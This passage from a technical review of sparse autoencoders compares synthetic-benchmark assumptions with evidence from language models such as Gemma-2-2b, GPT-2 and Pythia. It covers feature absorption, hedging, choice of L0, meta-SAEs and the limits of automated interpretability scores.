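**Equal strengths** make it easier to detect that a feature is present, but they can make its direction harder to find. The circle experiment shows this for curved features, and the SynthSAEBench test with more varied strengths suggests the same. Equal strengths also allow a child's latent to absorb its parent completely, while varied strengths made absorption partial.

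**Non-negative strengths** probably make the task easier, because they match what a latent can output. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that many concepts have two opposite sides, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. An ordinary SAE needs two latents for such a concept or loses one side of it. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same objection to ordinary SAEs. Zhu and colleagues' AbsTopK SAE instead keeps the k activations largest in absolute value.

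Nelson and colleagues compared TopK and AbsTopK SAEs on 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, with feature strengths that could be positive or negative. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, but non-negative latents would need 8,192 to cover both signs of every feature. Reconstruction error was 0.447 for the TopK SAE and 0.318 for the AbsTopK SAE. The average cosine between dictionaries from different training runs was 0.61 for TopK and 0.94 for AbsTopK, which measures agreement between runs, not recovery of the true features. They did not train the same TopK SAE on non-negative strengths, so the effect of the assumption about sign is an inference.

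It is also unclear how often real features have two sides. Zhu and colleagues report better reconstruction with AbsTopK on four language models, but Nelson and colleagues report slightly worse reconstruction on Pythia-160M.

**Random directions** are probably easier to separate than the directions in a trained network. When Nelson and colleagues drew the true directions in clusters instead, agreement between AbsTopK dictionaries fell from 0.94 to 0.80. With an encoder that refines its code over five steps, it fell only from 0.999 to 0.93. For ordinary TopK SAEs, agreement rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.63.

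Clusters are realistic, since Prieto and colleagues found that networks can place features that often occur together in similar directions. This would make an SAE's task harder in two ways, because the features with the most similar directions would also be the ones that most often occur together. A single latent for their shared direction would then reconstruct much of each feature, as in Zhang and colleagues' model of fruit. This is also an inference, because Nelson and colleagues clustered the directions but kept the features' strengths independent.

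**A known feature count** makes the task easier, because it lets the experimenter choose the right width and L0. The experiments on hedging and on wrong L0 values show what happens without that knowledge. But most of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs failed even with the right count.

When features are curved, it is unclear whether to count manifolds, dimensions or the latents needed to represent them. Bhalla and colleagues' data contain 48 manifolds, which span 126 dimensions. An ordinary SAE needs at least K + 1 non-negative latents to cover a centred K-dimensional manifold, so it would need at least 174 latents to represent all 48.

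## Do the same failures appear in language models?

Researchers can't compare an SAE's latents with a language model's true features, so they look for symptoms of each failure. They can test latents on a property they can label themselves, check how existing latents change when an SAE gains new ones, or compare SAEs with different widths and L0 values. However, a symptom can have more than one cause.

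### Absorption in a spelling test

The strongest evidence is for absorption. *A is for Absorption* tests whether latents detect the first letter of a word. The right answer is always known, and the hierarchy is strict, since "short" always starts with S. The team prompted Gemma-2-2b with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the new word, then picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. The SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind.

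No SAE matched the probes' F1, just as none did on the synthetic benchmark. At low L0 the latents had high precision but low recall, and at high L0 the reverse was true.

One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Zeroing this latent reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than zeroing any other latent. After the team removed the S direction from the latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

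In the last experiment, the model relied on the same direction for "short" that the probe had learned from S words in general. The model therefore probably doesn't store the spelling of "short" in some other way, which would have made the S latent right not to fire. The mixing is much harder to see here than in the toy experiments, where the child's latent had a cosine of 0.71 with the parent. A cosine of 0.12 could pass for ordinary overlap in a heat map.

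To measure how common such cases are, the team collected words that the probe classified correctly but on which the letter's latent did not fire. (If several latents shared a letter, such as one for capital L and one for small l, none of them could fire.) They counted a word as absorbed if it met two conditions:

- Setting one particular latent to zero hurt the model's score for the right letter, relative to the other letters, by at least 1.0 more than doing the same to any other latent.
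- That latent's direction had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. The cosine condition is weak, because two random directions in Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. The rate therefore depends mainly on the effect of removing the latent.

The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs on other language models. The absorption rate rose with width and sparsity and varied widely between letters. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found the same increases with width and sparsity in ReLU and TopK SAEs of three widths.

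These rates are probably underestimates, since they leave out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a letter together. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2b, because the model has moved the spelling information to the position where it gives its answer. First letters are also an unusual kind of parent feature. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts in GPT-2. Instead of removing latents, it measures how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes.

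Tying the encoder to the decoder prevented absorption in toy SAEs with enough latents, but *Broken Latents* reports that tied JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2b still showed absorption "or something similar". The post gives no rates. It attributes the problem to a shortage of latents, which also caused mixing in tied toy SAEs, so the remaining problem may be closer to hedging than to absorption.

### Measuring hedging by adding latents

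Chanin and colleagues measured hedging by adding latents to an SAE, which should remove hedged parts from the existing decoder directions. They trained an SAE with L latents on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents to a copy of it, and trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. Let δᵢ be the difference between latent i's decoder directions in the two final versions. The hedging degree is

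h = (1/L) Σᵢ (‖P_new δᵢ‖ − ‖P_rand δᵢ‖),

where P_new projects onto the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions and P_rand onto the space spanned by 64 random ones. The subtraction is meant to remove the overlap that would arise from noise.

In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the hedging degree fell sharply as width rose from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero. It was especially high at widths of 4,096 and below. Width affected it much more than L0 or the choice of layer did.

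Both findings fit the synthetic experiments, but neither is strong evidence. The fall is partly built into the measure, because 64 new latents are a 50 per cent increase for the narrowest SAE and a 0.1 per cent increase for the widest. If they caused the same total change in both, the average change per latent would be 512 times smaller in the widest SAE. A value above zero could also arise because the subtraction removes too little. A language model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and the noise in training may favour those directions, while random directions do not.

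BatchTopK SAEs appeared to hedge more than L1 SAEs. This would be expected from the single-latent experiments, in which a strong enough L1 penalty stopped a latent from mixing in a positively correlated feature.

### Is there a right L0 for a language model?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b, at a range of L0 values. They had no true L0 to compare with, so they measured decoder pairwise cosine similarity, which rises when latents share features, and performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks. In both models, probing worked best at an L0 of around 200, just above the point where cosine similarity began to rise steeply.

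The steep rise at low L0 resembles the toy results, but the best L0 is less clear. The Llama curve had a distinct minimum, but the curve for layer 5 of Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, with its lowest point somewhere in that range. In layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. Probing F1 in that layer differed by less than 0.1 between the best and worst L0, even though the L0 values ran into the thousands.

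There may be no single L0 that suits every latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also measured how strongly each decoder direction projected onto ordinary inputs. A clean latent should have a projection near zero on most inputs, while mixing features should widen the spread. The spread was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a new group of very strong projections appeared. They suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. In *A is for Absorption*, the best L0 also differed between letters. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0, while others did best at about 30 to 50.

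The letter test results are also inconsistent with an L0 of 200. On average, first-letter latents had their highest F1 at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2b's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. The SAEs differed in design and width, but part of the discrepancy probably comes from the scores, since weak false firings lower F1 more than they lower probing scores.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso claim that most SAEs in use have too low an L0, based partly on how many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The probing results support the claim, but someone who needs individual latents to fire at the right times might still do better with an L0 below 100.

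### Breaking latents into parts

Composed latents are harder to test for, because a researcher has to show that a latent for one apparent concept is a combination. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 Small. The original SAE had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

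The parts were often meaningful. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E. To test this more widely, Leask and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to pick a latent from five candidates, given descriptions of the latent's parts. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

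The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would explain less than a tenth of another random direction, so the latents do share parts. The parts also resembled the latents of narrower SAEs trained on GPT-2's activations.

This doesn't show why the latents share parts. The Einstein latent could be a combination of the kind Till predicted. It could also be a case of absorption, since the name always starts with E. Or the network's own direction for Einstein could lie close to its directions for science and Germany, as Prieto and colleagues found for words that often occur together. In that case, the meta-SAE would break down the latent even though it was correct.

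Leask and colleagues also moved latents from one SAE into another, which they call stitching. In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in a narrower SAE with 768. Adding latents of this kind to the narrower SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so the narrower SAE had been missing information. This supports an assumption behind the hedging experiments, that narrow SAEs leave some features without a latent. Some of the other latents in wider SAEs closely resembled several narrow latents, as combinations of those latents would.

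### Evidence that wider SAEs recover more

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about wide SAEs. They assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed feature directions and that the SAE may use as many latents per input as there are features present. They prove that, under some further conditions on the data, even a dictionary with too few latents approximately recovers the most common features. The result covers each feature that is common enough compared with all the features too rare to get a latent, taken together. This is compatible with hedging, because rare features pull a latent only slightly away from the right direction.

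If the theory is right, a wider SAE should keep the features that a narrower one found and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every wider SAE.

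They also tested hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. At every level, the average F1 was highest in one of the two widest SAEs, so extra width helped with both parents and children. The table shows one example, the latent that best detected words starting with "a". Each figure is the share of words with a given beginning on which the latent fired.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
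|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

With 2,048 latents, the SAE shows the signs of absorption. The latent for "a" misses most words starting with "ab", "ap" or "as", and the latents for those beginnings also contain some of the "a" direction. With 131,072 latents, the "a" latent works again, and each of the four longer beginnings has its own latent too. (Peng and colleagues identified the mixtures by using the widest SAE's latents as stand-ins for the true features, so their analysis cannot show that those latents are themselves clean.)

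The two widest SAEs also had a higher k, 128 compared with 32 for SAEs with up to 4,096 latents. When Peng and colleagues raised k in the narrower SAEs to match the widest, the dip in the middle disappeared. They suggest that limiting the code too tightly may be the main reason parent latents stop working.

This makes the conflict with *A is for Absorption* smaller than it looks. That paper found that absorption increases with width but decreases as L0 rises. Peng and colleagues raised both, and the higher k may have outweighed the greater width. Letting more latents fire prevented absorption on these embedding models, a possibility the synthetic BatchTopK run had left open.

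A higher L0 may not cure absorption everywhere. Any L1 penalty, however small, favors absorption, whereas a TopK SAE has no such penalty. The theory also assumes that a child feature can be stronger than its parent. An absorbing latent adds the parent in proportion to the child, so it adds too much when the child is strong and the parent is weak, and the parent's latent cannot go negative to correct this. In the toy experiments the two strengths were equal or nearly so, so absorption added almost no error. Nobody knows which case is more typical of language models. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on residual streams, where *A is for Absorption* found absorption.

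The same explanation might apply to the composed latents in GPT-2. The SAEs that Leask and colleagues studied had between 768 and 98,304 latents, but their L0 stayed between 35 and 44. If the wider SAEs needed a higher L0, training would have favored latents that combine features.

Leask and colleagues had described latents from wide SAEs as mixtures of latents from narrower ones. Peng and colleagues also did the reverse. One latent in an SAE with 4,096 latents responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers, and they could write it as a mixture of separate latents from the widest SAE. Since both descriptions work, being able to write one SAE's latents in terms of another's does not establish which set is closer to the true features.

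### Replacing the one-pass encoder

There is less evidence from language models about the amortisation gap. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs, which use one-pass encoders, with BeFOND, a method that does not rely on a one-pass encoder. As width rose from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, BeFOND's accuracy at detecting concepts with a single latent rose from 0.771 to 0.789. Its score for changing one attribute without disturbing others rose from 0.786 to 0.827. Both gains were larger than those of the ordinary SAEs.

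At the largest width, BeFOND matched the single-latent score of a Gemma Scope SAE after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the SAE. These results suggest that one-pass encoders don't capture some of the benefit of extra latents. But BeFOND also changes how the dictionary is learned, so the encoder may not account for the whole difference.

### Interpretable latents in random networks

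Most researchers judge language-model SAEs by whether people or other models can describe what the latents respond to. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this standard by comparing trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained TopK SAEs on both.

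A language model wrote a description of each latent from examples of text that activated it. The model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other examples activated the latent. In the larger models, latents from random networks often scored about as well as latents from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, which removed any consistent information about the words. Scores then fell almost to chance.

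The likely reason is that a random network still carries information about which word it received. Its SAE latents tended to fire on one token or a few, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that average interpretability scores can fail to reflect this difference, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks.

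A latent for the word "dog" in a random network could even correctly recover a feature, since the word is present in the input, but the network would not have learned that feature. A high interpretability score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has recovered the features a model learned in training.

Such scores can also miss the failures found in synthetic data. The S latent in Gemma-2-2b is easy to describe as a detector for words starting with S, and the examples used to score it might never include an exception such as "short". The scores depend only on when a latent fires, so they would not show that the "short" latent adds the S direction to the reconstruction. They would miss hedging in a decoder direction for the same reason, unless the hedging also affected when the latent fired.
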